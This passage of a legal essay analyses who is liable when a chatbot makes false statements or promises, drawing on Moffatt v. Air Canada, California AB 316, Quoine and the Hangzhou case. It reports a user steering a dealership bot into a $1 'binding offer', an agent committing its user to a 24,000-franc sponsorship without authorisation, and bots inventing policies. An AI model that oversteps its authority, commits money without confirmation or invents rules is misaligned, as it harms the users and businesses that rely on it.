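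On manipulation, the Taskforce compares the deployer with a knife maker, who knows that criminals misuse knives, but a criminal's independent decision normally breaks the chain of causation. A deployer would likewise probably not be liable for misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or the deployer could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the AI's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the deployer to be liable.

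This comparison fits the trickster who demands $1,000 better than it fits the opponent, who tricked nobody. From the opponent's point of view, the campaign gave strangers a chatbot knowing, as the texting executive Nathan Rifkin warned, that people can lead such bots into saying terrible things in a candidate's voice. A trickster who needs forty messages to get past the filters might break the chain of causation, but if one message is enough, the safeguards were poor.

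The instrument theory seems the better starting point. It matches what courts have done so far, and it doesn't require them to pretend that a model has authority or a job. But it doesn't fully deal with users who cause the false statement themselves. In those cases courts should ask, as the agency analogy suggests, whether the person complaining reasonably believed that the sponsor was speaking.

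### California's bar on blaming the machine

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, rules out one of Aesthetify's arguments. It covers lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. In the campaign example, this includes the model provider, the vendor and the sponsor. None of them may assert as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

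The statute still lets defendants raise other defences, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and comparative fault (the share of the blame that belongs to somebody else). TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that courts might read the bill as shutting out *any* evidence about an AI system. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records late amendments, dated 2 September 2025, that clarified the point. The same analysis reports a warning from the Senate Appropriations Committee that state and local agencies using AI might face more liability, so the legislature knew that public bodies could be defendants too.

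If the Hamm case had been a Californian claim for damages, Aesthetify could not have argued that its bot acted autonomously. It could still have shown that its documents were accurate, as evidence of care, and Curia Consulting's role would have been disputed as a matter of comparative fault. The unforeseeability defence would also have remained fully available. A campaign may not plead that its bot acted on its own, but it may plead that nobody could have foreseen the bot inventing a fraud conviction. For a language model these two pleas are nearly the same, since the part that nobody foresaw is the part that nobody told it to write. If courts ask whether the campaign could foresee the exact sentence, they will in effect allow the barred autonomy defence, but if they ask about the kind of harm, as Blycha and colleagues would, the unforeseeability defence will seldom succeed.

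AB 316 also bars a defence without establishing whose statement it is. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) states that plaintiffs must still establish every element of their claims. In a defamation case, one element is that the defendant published the statement. A campaign that denies publishing the bot's words is contesting that element, which is not quite the same as raising a defence, and the statute does not make clear whether its ban covers such a denial. The ban also presupposes harm to the plaintiff. The German consumer association had suffered none, so a suit like that one might fall outside the statute.

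### Operational agency

Mukherjee and Chang think that such rules leave a large gap, which they call the "accountability chasm". A model's independence obscures the link between a person's instruction and the result, and nobody can hold the model responsible instead because it is not a legal person. They propose "operational agency", under which a court would examine the system as though it had aims, foresight and standards of care, and use the findings as evidence about the people who built, configured and ran it. They reject making AI systems legal persons, because a machine without assets could shield the people who profit from it.

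The proposal looks at three features of a system. Its *goal-directedness* stands in for intent, as shown by what people designed it to pursue, such as the objective rewarded in training. Mukherjee and Chang contrast a system rewarded for getting round copyright protection, which would show specific intent, with one that maximises user engagement at all costs, which would point to recklessness or negligence. *Predictive processing* stands in for foresight. If the system's own logs contain risk scores or warnings, the company that kept them can hardly call the risk unknowable. *Safety architecture* stands in for the standard of care. A causal graph then connects developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users so that a court can divide the blame among them.

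For the conviction claim, the opponent's lawyers would therefore look for three kinds of evidence. A system prompt telling the bot to bring up the opponent's misdeeds at every opportunity would bear on intent. A decision to send the sentence after a filter had logged it as unsupported would bear on foresight. The lack of any filter would bear on care.

For the last of these Mukherjee and Chang use a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a defendant is careless if

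$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of a precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. Take the refund claim, with invented numbers. A fixed, human-written refund reply costs the campaign $500 to set up. Without it, one in ten of the 200 donors who ask about refunds gets a wrong answer and loses $50. The expected loss is 200 × 0.1 × $50 = $1,000, so leaving out the fixed reply was careless. With only 50 such donors the expected loss falls to $250, and the formula excuses the campaign, although each misled donor has lost just as much as before.

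The obvious objection to a new legal fiction is that there may be no liability gap for it to fill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, explaining why the state should ban the autonomy defence, said there were no examples of defendants succeeding with it. The only attempt it cited was Air Canada's, which failed. The Hamm court held the company behind the bot responsible under an existing statute and a precedent about contract software, and the Taskforce sees no need for a new liability regime in England. If ordinary law already holds the people in charge responsible, a new legal fiction would mainly add work for expert witnesses.

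Mukherjee and Chang could answer that these cases are few and easy, and that they all concern false information on companies' own websites. They could also point to claims that require a state of mind, such as deceit, where holding out and control determine whose words they are but not what anyone intended. For those claims, a system prompt or a filter log could be the best evidence. The reward function would be much less useful, because it normally belongs to the model provider, and a campaign that has never seen it can't have expressed any intention through it.

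## When the sponsor must honour what the model promised

A sponsor that answers for its model's words may owe the listener either what she lost by believing them, under the law on false statements, or what she was promised, under contract law. The difference matters little in the running example, where the bot told a voter that donations were refundable for 60 days and she gave $50 because of it. She would get $50 either way.

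With a car, the gap between compensation for a false statement and enforcement of a contract is wider. In 2026 a Toronto man named Giacomelli asked BMW Toronto to buy back his 2021 X3. According to The Drive, somebody called "Quinn" texted him an offer of C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on the car. Soon afterwards a salesperson phoned to say that the offer was invalid and that Quinn was a chatbot, which Giacomelli had not known. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) explains that the bot had confused his loan balance with the dealership's price. Giacomelli had lost very little by then, so compensation for the false statement would have been small. Under a contract, he could have demanded the full price, which was reportedly about C$7,000 too high. The dealership reinstated the offer after CBC News got in touch, so no court had to decide which remedy applied.

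*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the best-known chatbot case, was about compensation, so it does not settle when a chatbot's promise makes a contract.

### Contracts with nobody at the other end

A contract needs an offer, an acceptance and, in common-law countries, consideration, meaning something given in exchange for the promise. If a reasonable listener would have understood the words as an offer, courts treat them as one, even if the speaker was privately reluctant.

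Contract law can accommodate machines fairly easily. In 1971 the English judge Lord Denning said that the owner of a car park's ticket machine makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and the driver accepts by putting money in. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal cited his analysis and a 2007 English case about software that priced and issued insurance policies without referring back to the insurers. An insurer was bound by a policy even if it did not yet know the policy existed.

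In both cases, however, people had set the terms or the formula beforehand, whereas nobody at the Senate campaign chose to offer a 60-day refund to donors who change their minds.

In the United States the relevant statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer. Section 14 appears in the same words in the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* and the Maine Legislature's *Automated transaction*. Under it, a person can form a contract with an "electronic agent", here meaning a program that acts without human review. Two such programs can also form a contract with each other, even if no individual "was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The campaign therefore could not avoid a contract by showing that no staffer saw the message. But section 14 doesn't turn every message into an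 offer, and ordinary contract law determines the terms.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it, but it fits language models better than the American Act. Article 1 expressly covers non-deterministic systems, which can produce different outputs from the same input. Under article 7, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the output is attributed to the person who uses the system to produce it, and the fact that the output was unexpected is not enough to deny that attribution.

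UNCITRAL's official guide (2025) suggests looking for the person with the strongest link to the output, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. These factors point to the campaign more than to its vendor.

### The refund promise as a contract

The donor's best argument is that she gave $50 after asking about refunds and receiving an answer. A reasonable person in her place would take the answer as a term on which the campaign accepts money, and her payment as acceptance of that term. Her $50 is also the consideration.

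The campaign has two decent replies. One is that a donation is a gift, not a bargain, so neither side meant to create legal obligations. American courts can get around this with promissory estoppel, which makes a promise binding without a bargain if the promisor should have expected someone to act on it, that person did, and only enforcement would avoid injustice. A campaign that sets up a bot to answer donors should expect them to act on its answers. English law is less helpful to the donor, since estoppel there is generally a defence, not a ground for suing.

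The campaign might also point to the payment page, where the small print may say that donations are final. If she clicked to agree, she did so after receiving the text message. But her question and the answer were both specific, and courts sometimes prefer a specific assurance to standard terms. In 1976, for instance, the English Court of Appeal held a carrier to its spoken promise to ship containers below deck, despite printed conditions to the contrary.

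If she had donated last week and asked about refunds only today, she would have given nothing in exchange for the promise. The campaign would probably owe her nothing under contract law, unless she gave something up because of the promise, such as the chance to dispute the card payment in time.

### When a mistake excuses the sponsor

If a court finds a contract, the campaign will argue that the refund term was a mistake. *Quoine* is the leading decision on mistakes in contracts made by machines, although neither side used a language model.

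Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. In April 2017, after a password change, it forgot to update the program that supplied most of the exchange's orders. Orders became scarce, and the exchange's software automatically closed two customers' positions at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether when there were too few orders to calculate a real one. Thirteen trades went through at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

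The majority held that a contract formed when one program accepted the other's offer, although no person knew of the trade or its price. At common law, a party can escape such a contract for mistake only if it was wrong about a term and the other party knew it. Quoine lost under this rule and under a looser one that Singapore also recognises, which applies if the other party behaved unconscionably and ought to have known of the mistake.

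The programs had worked as designed, so nobody was mistaken about the price as a term of the contract. The customers' only mistake was to assume that the exchange would not break down. Since a program has no knowledge, the judges examined what B2C2's programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades, and found that he had not set the price to exploit anybody's error.

The judges tied this reasoning to deterministic programs, which always give the same response to the same input. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses the non-deterministic systems they left aside. With a chatbot, part of the problem disappears because the listener is a person, so a court can consider directly what that person knew.

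In December 2023, visitors to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealership, found that its ChatGPT-based assistant would talk about almost anything. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, one of them, Chris Bakke, told it to agree with whatever the customer said and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer. It then agreed to sell him a new Chevy Tahoe for $1. Bakke knew that the assistant had agreed because he had told it to. *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (Business Insider, 2023) remarked that the offer was not binding, and there is no sign that anybody sued.

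The remark is surely right. No reasonable buyer believes that a dealership sells new cars for a dollar, least of all a buyer who dictated the words of the offer. Even if there had been a contract, it would not have bound the dealership, because he knew that the price was not a real one. In 2005 Singapore's courts refused for the same reason to enforce orders for printers worth S$3,854 that a website had listed at S$66 through an employee's mistake. The buyers had realised that the price was wrong.

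Smaller errors are harder to judge. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper misprinted a California dealer's price for a used Jaguar as $25,995 instead of $37,995, and the buyer did not know about the mistake. The state's Supreme Court found a valid contract but released the dealer from it, because the error was honest and a $12,000 loss would have made enforcement unconscionable.

BMW Toronto could have tried a similar argument. It might also have argued that Giacomelli had no offer left to accept, because at common law a counteroffer normally ends the offer it answers. Giacomelli had answered Quinn's offer by asking for C$28,500, according to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer*. Quinn replied that "the team" would consider it, and then wrote "Let's lock in today at 3:30".

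Neither argument helps the Senate campaign. The donor had no reason to suspect a mistake, since shops routinely give refunds within 60 days, and a $50 loss is not unconscionable. American courts also leave the risk of a mistake with a party that knew its information was incomplete and went ahead anyway. That fairly describes anyone who has a language model answer donors.

The Model Law contains an optional rule for this situation. Under article 8, a listener may not rely on an automated system's output if two conditions hold:

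- the party behind the system could not reasonably have expected the output, and
- the listener knew, or should have known, that this party did not expect it.

The campaign fails the second condition, and probably the first, because wrong answers about refunds are a predictable fault in a fundraising bot. The one-dollar car is a harder case. Bakke plainly meets the second condition, but Aharon Horwitz, whose company Fullpath supplied the bot, told Business Insider that anybody who wants a chatbot to do silly tricks can get it to. If the trade commonly knows this, the dealer could have expected such a trick, and article 8 would not protect it. A judge could avoid this absurd result by asking whether the dealer could have expected a one-dollar Tahoe, rather than a prank of some kind. The dealer would also keep its other defences under ordinary contract law, which article 8 leaves in place.

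### The 100,000-yuan promise

A court in China has refused to enforce a chatbot's promise. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot app about a university for a sibling who was applying, City News Service reports. The chatbot gave him false information about a campus. When he objected, it insisted that it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan ($14,400, by Sixth Tone's conversion) if it was wrong. It admitted the error once he produced the university's own admissions information. It also suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, and he sued the company that had developed and ran the app for 9,999 yuan.

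The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. A Zhejiang legal newspaper's account, 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), gives the court's four reasons for finding that the promise was not the company's:

1. An AI has no legal personality, so it cannot act as the company's messenger, agent or representative.
2. The company had not used the model as a tool for setting or conveying its own intentions.
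3. Neither general opinion nor business custom yet gave Liang reason to trust a randomly generated promise.
4. Nothing showed that the company had ever said it would stand by the model's output.

If the first reason were enough alone, it would free every sponsor from every chatbot promise, and the court would not have needed the second. Under the second reason, a company could still be bound if it does convey its intentions through a model. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), written by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, also ties the finding to the specific circumstances of the case.

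The Senate campaign's circumstances are quite different. Liang's app answered questions about anything, and its developer had no position on any university's campuses. The campaign put its own compliance page in the folder and set the bot to answer donors in the campaign's name. A 60-day refund is also an ordinary thing to promise, unlike the bizarre 100,000-yuan penalty for a wrong answer. The campaign would lose on the second and third reasons, and could defend itself on the fourth only if it had told donors that the bot could not make commitments. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who commented on the judgment in 浙江法治报, lists the user agreement among the things the court took into account, but a voter who answers a text message has usually not agreed to one.

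Liang's claim for compensation failed as well. The court required proof of fault, and the company had displayed prominent warnings and used retrieval to improve accuracy. He also produced no evidence of loss.

### What the log would prove

Disputes over promises depend on who said what, and when, and a chatbot leaves a better record of this than a salesperson does. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) bases a theory of liability on those records. The theory concerns tort, not contract, but the records are useful evidence in both.

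In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

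Yao would have a court use the log to answer four questions about the step that caused the harm. The table applies them to the Davos deal and the refund reply.

| Question for the log | Davos sponsorship | Refund reply |
|---|---|---|
| Did a person set an overall objective? | Yes, access to Davos | Yes, answering voters and winning support |
| Does a chain of steps connect the objective to the harm? | Probably, if the agent treated sponsorship as a way in | Yes, she asked before she gave |
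| Was the step within the permissions granted? | Depends on the settings; he had asked only for a slot or meetings | Answering refund questions, yes; inventing a refund rule, no |
| Did it cross a high-risk line without confirmation? | Yes, a five-figure commitment overnight | Arguably, since it had legal consequences, though small ones |

On these answers, both agents pursued an authorised aim by unauthorised means. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, where the client who sets only the goal is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Much of the blame would then move to whoever built or deployed the tool without a spending cap or a confirmation step. (If the agent had swapped the aim for one of its own, Yao would treat it like an employee off on a private errand, and the user's liability would fall away entirely.)

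This may comfort Heyneman, but it doesn't settle whether he owed the Swiss side 24,000 francs. The instructions, settings and any approvals in the log show what he authorised. The messages show what the businessman saw, which would count if a court applied apparent authority by analogy. If the messages looked like those of an assistant with power to commit money, Heyneman's narrow request helps him little. But if they made clear that an AI was negotiating overnight for one individual, the businessman should perhaps have waited for confirmation.

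The campaign's log would show the exact words of the refund reply, the donation that followed it, and the compliance page from which the bot took the 60 days. The most damaging entry would be one showing that a staffer had read the same false answer in another conversation on Monday and left the bot running, because the campaign could then hardly claim on Thursday that the answer was unexpected. The Singapore Court of Appeal was considering the reverse situation, in which a trader discovers the other side's mistake and lets the program run, but it too counted knowledge gained up to the moment of contract. Yao argues that courts should hold missing records against whoever controlled them, so deleting the log would not protect the campaign.

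### Why governments can usually go back on their word

A city that buys printers through a bot makes contracts like anybody else, though it can still object that nobody had authority to agree to the deal. Most of what public bodies tell people, however, concerns what the law requires or which benefits it provides, and courts are very reluctant to hold governments to wrong answers about either.

The American rule, which goes back to *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), is that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official has exceeded his authority. In that case, a federal insurer's local representatives had told an Idaho farmer that his reseeded wheat qualified for cover, although the published regulations excluded it. Drought destroyed the crop, and the Supreme Court refused to make the insurer pay.

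*Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) looks even more like a chatbot error. A retired Navy welder asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. Navy staff gave him out-of-date information, and he lost six months of payments by following it. The Supreme Court held that he could not recover them because the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only as Congress has provided, and officials could otherwise spend public money by giving wrong advice. It also feared that liability would lead agencies to give less advice rather than better advice.

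The court did not rule out all estoppel against the government, but such claims rarely succeed. New York's courts are about as strict. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), a developer had put up a 31-storey building under a permit the city had issued by mistake. The city revoked the permit, and the developer eventually took down twelve storeys.

English law has a gentler doctrine, legitimate expectation, under which courts can hold a public body to a promise that was clear, unambiguous and unqualified. In *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had promised a small group of severely disabled patients that they could live in a particular home for life, and the Court of Appeal stopped it from closing the home. But a promise cannot give a public body a power that Parliament has withheld, so a café that needs a licence by law still needs one even if the council's chatbot says otherwise.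 The council would also argue that the chatbot had no authority to decide anything, and that an accuracy warning beside the chat window qualified whatever it said.

### MyCity

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that, according to the chatbot, employers could take a share of their workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in the city. Mayor Eric Adams defended the project and kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in January 2026 that the city would get rid of it to save money.

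If a city's chatbot tells a shopkeeper she can stop accepting cash, and the city then fines her for doing so, she can't hold the city to the chatbot's answer. The City Council made the rule about cash, and a chatbot can't repeal it. *Parkview* is squarely against her, and she relied on much less than the signed permit in that case.

The shopkeeper's better argument, as a defence to the fine, is that the city is punishing her for following its own advice. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned the convictions of witnesses who had refused to answer a state commission's questions after the commission told them they were entitled to refuse. The Court treated the convictions as a kind of entrapment. It is unclear whether a court would extend this defence from officials to a chatbot, and from criminal convictions to a city fine. The warning on the page would count against her,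 because the defence requires reasonable reliance.

If she sued for her losses instead, she would face New York's immunity rules. In *McLean v. City of New York* (2009), the state's highest court rejected a mother's claim against the city, even though she had relied on disastrously wrong city information about a day-care provider.

This rule is harsh on people who asked the city in good faith, especially when the city advertised a bot to answer their questions. The bot's answer about tips shows the case for the rule. The law gives tips to the waiters, who never asked the bot anything. If the city were bound by its mistake, their employer could keep the money.

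## False claims made to customers

Businesses have no immunity like New York City's. A customer who can't prove a contract may still have a claim if the company's chatbot misled her. She may be able to sue for *negligent misrepresentation*, a tort that compensates people who lose money by relying on a careless false statement. Consumer and advertising law also forbids businesses to mislead customers, usually even if the business wasn't careless. Regulators do most of the enforcement of that law, though in some countries consumer associations and customers can sue too.

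The tort is harder to prove. In the best-known chatbot decision anywhere, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the claimant had to show that:

1. the company owed the claimant a duty of care;
2. its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
3. it made the statement negligently;
4. the claimant reasonably relied on it;
5. the reliance caused a loss.

### The bereavement fare

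Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers who "have already travelled" could still get the reduced rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another Air Canada page, where the stated policy excluded requests made after the trip.

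Moffatt also phoned the airline, and a representative said the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. There was no evidence that the representative mentioned claiming it afterwards. Moffatt bought a ticket out for C$794.98 and a ticket home for C$845.38, and applied for the refund the day before flying home. Air Canada refused. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that the reply had linked to the correct page.

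Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, found that Air Canada owed its passenger a duty of care because of their commercial relationship. The chatbot's statement was plainly misleading, since it contradicted the page it linked to. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". The famous phrase is therefore his paraphrase. The airline's own wording was odder, because it would also have excused Air Canada for its human staff's mistakes. Rivers answered that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

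Rivers's finding on care is the least supported part of the decision. Air Canada had told him nothing about how the chatbot was built or tested. He noted that the airline had not explained why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Those are good reasons to think Moffatt's reliance was reasonable, but they don't identify anything the airline did wrong when it set up the chatbot, so Rivers in effect inferred the carelessness from the error. This is presumably what DLA Piper meant when it described the courts as holding companies strictly liable. But a sponsor with test results and review logs would be in a better position than Air Canada, which offered no evidence of care.

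Rivers worked out that both flights would have cost C$979.48 at the reduced fare, taxes included, and set this against the C$1,630.36 that he understood Moffatt to have paid. The difference, C$650.88, was the damages. Interest of C$36.14 and tribunal fees of C$125 brought the total to C$812.02. (The two tickets actually add up to C$1,640.36. Rivers had corrected Moffatt's sum, which was right, and the award is C$10 too low.)

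Damages for a false statement should put the claimant in the position they would have been in without it, and Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare. Yet the award gave Moffatt a trip at the reduced fare the chatbot had offered. On these facts, compensation came to the same amount as making the airline honor that offer.

Lawyers often cite the case, but it is a weak precedent. Rivers decided it in a small claims tribunal, on written submissions from a passenger without a lawyer and an airline represented by an employee, and his decision doesn't bind other courts. Wong, writing for English barristers, says it is apparently the only authority directly on point and notes that Rivers cited no authority when he found the duty of care.

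The chatbot may not have been a language model. Moffatt used it nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system it was. The reply, which included a link and mentioned a form, could easily have been a stock answer written by a person. If so, somebody at the airline or its vendor wrote a false sentence about the airline's own policy, and that is much easier to call careless than a false sentence made up by a model.

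### Proving carelessness when nobody wrote the sentence

When a chatbot generates its own sentences, the sponsor holds most of the evidence of careless design, testing or deployment that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce would look for. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce expects that English courts could draw inferences against a defendant who failed to keep relevant records, or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. On a smaller point, Air Canada produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, and Rivers similarly assumed that this was because the evidence would not have helped.

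The Taskforce also thinks the company whose customers use the chatbot is a more likely defendant than the firm that developed the model or the application, because the developer is unlikely to count as "making a statement" to those customers. A customer misled by a shop's chatbot would normally bring a claim against the shop.

English customers have an additional claim if the false statement led them into a contract with the business. Slaughter and May mention liability for negligent misrepresentation under statute as well as in tort. The statute, the Misrepresentation Act 1967, reverses the burden of proof, so the business must show that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement, and did believe it, up to the time of the contract. That is hard to show when nobody at the business had seen the statement. A judge could ask instead whether the business reasonably believed that its chatbot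 was reliable, but the Act refers to belief in the facts stated. On a literal reading, a sponsor could almost never defend an unreviewed reply, however well it had tested the system.

The donor in the running example would have trouble proving the first element, a duty of care. The duty in Moffatt came from a commercial relationship, and a campaign doesn't sell the donor anything. Many American courts follow the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which limits this tort to information supplied to guide others "in their business transactions", and a $50 gift to a candidate hardly qualifies. Even a shop's customer with a perfect case would seldom find it worth suing over $50.

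### Misleading without meaning to

Consumer law deals better with small losses because a regulator can act for everybody at once. In the UK, the main regulator is the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). According to its guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published on 9 March 2026, a business is responsible for what an AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another firm designed or supplied the agent. A British sponsor therefore could not avoid responsibility by blaming its vendor, just as the clinic in the Hamm case could not.

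The CMA expects a business to test its agent before launch and to have someone with appropriate experience regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers. If the agent goes wrong, the business should correct it quickly, for instance by changing the prompt, especially if the agent reaches many people or vulnerable ones. In one CMA example, an agent handles refund requests, and the reviewer should check that its decisions reflect the nature of each request and any differences in time limits or amounts due. The Senate campaign's refund reply failed on these points.

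A business that breaks consumer law faces a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and the authorities may also make it compensate the customers. The guidance contains no promise that careful monitoring will excuse a business whose agent misleads people anyway.

European case law is stricter than many sponsors would expect. In 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a single wrong answer to one customer can be a misleading commercial practice. A Hungarian cable company, UPC, had told a subscriber the wrong end date for the period his bill covered. He cancelled relying on that date and ended up paying two providers at once. The court held that it made no difference that UPC had not meant to mislead him, or that he could have found out the correct date. Two years earlier, the same court had held that an Austrian travel agency's false claim to be the only seller of certain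 hotel rooms could be misleading, even though the agency had taken care to get the hotels' written promise of exclusivity.

If a court applied these rulings to Moffatt's chatbot, neither the link to the correct page nor evidence of testing would be a defence for the airline. Under the UPC ruling, a chatbot's reply can count as a commercial practice even if it is private or brief.

### The Federal Trade Commission's chatbot cases

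In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a 1914 statute that forbids deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone, or that anyone relied on the statement and lost money. Customers can't sue under this statute, but most states have consumer laws that let them sue.

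Most of the FTC's recent AI cases, including the two described here, are about what people said to sell AI, not what a chatbot said. In August 2025 the FTC (2025) sued Air AI, which had advertised its "conversational AI" as a replacement for human customer service staff. The settlement includes an $18 million judgment, but CFO Dive reports that the operators will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest. A year later the FTC (2026) finalised orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms pay $930,000 in total over an AI marketing service called "Active Listening".

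The commission brought a more relevant case in January 2026, when it sued JustAnswer, a website where people pay to ask lawyers, vets and other experts questions. JD Supra's *Ask and You Shall Receive a Recurring Subscription* summarises the allegation that the site's AI chatbot told visitors they could join for a nominal, fully refundable fee. Connecticut Public (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company charged customers both the $1 or $5 fee and a much higher monthly subscription as soon as they signed up. The case is before a federal court in Northern California.

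The FTC's complaint is about how JustAnswer had chosen to charge people. By that account, the chatbot passed on the company's misleading offer and did not hallucinate, so the case is less like that of the Senate campaign's bot than a false statement about refunds makes it sound. Legally this difference should not matter, since intent is irrelevant and a hallucinated refund rule misleads a customer just as well.

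It is more doubtful that the FTC would pursue a company over a hallucination. Holland & Knight (2026) describes a "dual approach" in which the commission has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do while still pursuing companies that make false statements about them. A wrong answer to a customer from a sponsor's model doesn't fit neatly into either category. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, the FTC proposed a policy statement in July 2026 under which companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws risk deceiving consumers. The proposal treats a model's outputs as potentially deceptive, but it is aimed at deliberate changes and doesn't cover a bot that misstates a refund policy.

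### Sam from customer support

Many disputes over chatbots never reach a regulator. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by the start-up Anysphere, were logged out when they switched devices. Some wrote to customer support, and an AI bot using the name "Sam" replied by email that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that the bot had invented the policy.

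The story spread through developers' forums within days, and users reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder, then wrote on Reddit, "Hey! We have no such policy." He blamed "a front-line AI support bot" and, according to eWeek, later traced the logouts to a security update. He apologised, and the matter seems to have ended there.

Most of these users had no realistic negligence claim, because they had lost little but time and patience. Consumer law suits them better, since in the UK and the EU it covers decisions to cancel as well as decisions to buy. A false statement about how many devices a subscription covers could therefore be misleading even though it led customers to cancel. But those laws protect people who buy for private purposes, and many of Cursor's users were professional developers. The bot's human name would also have interested the CMA, which tells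 businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with AI if knowing this might affect the customer's decisions.

Unusually, the error hurt Anysphere more than its customers, so the company had a strong reason to correct it quickly. By contrast, a bot that wrongly tells customers they have no right to a refund saves its sponsor money, and the customers may never find out that it was wrong.

### What an accuracy warning is worth

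Most sponsors now put a warning such as "AI can make mistakes" near the chat window. The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada leaves open what effect such a warning has, because Moffatt had apparently seen none, or at least Air Canada didn't rely on one.

A warning can help the sponsor defend a negligence claim in several ways. In the leading English case, from 1963, an advertising agency lost about £17,000 after a bank gave a favourable report on one of the agency's clients. The House of Lords held that a careless statement could create liability, but the bank won because it had given the report "without responsibility". A warning might also make it unreasonable for the customer to rely on the answer, or show that the customer was partly to blame. It makes it harder to show that the sponsor presented the bot as speaking for it, although according to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks the provider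 may still be implying something about the tool's testing or accuracy.

Consumers have some protection against this. In 1989 the House of Lords refused to let a surveyor rely on a similar clause against the buyer of a modest house, partly because he knew that buyers like her depended on his valuation. A shop that replaces its helpline with a bot similarly knows that its customers depend on the bot's answers. Wong makes the related argument that it would be odd if someone who gave detailed legal or medical advice for a fee could reduce her duty to nothing with a general warning. Morgan (2026), in *Who pays when AI gets it wrong?*, adds that the Taskforce thinks private users are generally less likely than commercial ones to have their damages cut for their own carelessness.

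A warning that "AI can make mistakes" matters much less under consumer law. It counts only as part of the overall impression an ordinary customer gets, and the FTC has long told advertisers that small print can qualify a claim but can't make up for a false one. If a bot wrongly says that donations are refundable for 60 days, the warning doesn't even qualify that claim, because it doesn't tell the customer which answers are wrong, and she asked the bot because she didn't know the rule. The CMA's guidance includes no exception for bots that carry a warning.

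The courts have differed on this, partly because they applied different legal tests. In Liang's case, the Hangzhou court had to decide whether the company was at fault, so its warnings were evidence that it had taken care. In the Hamm case, fault was irrelevant, and the court considered how people looking for a beauty clinic would understand the bot's answers.

The subject of the question probably matters too. Liang could look up a university's campuses at least as easily as the chatbot's developer could, whereas the clinic knew its doctors' qualifications and Air Canada knew its own fares. It therefore seems fair to expect Liang to check the answer, but unfair to expect that of the clinic's or Air Canada's customers. This doesn't explain every case. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a 2025 defamation case, a Georgia court counted ChatGPT's warnings in OpenAI's favour, while the Munich court held Google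 liable for false AI summaries, which normally carry a similar warning.

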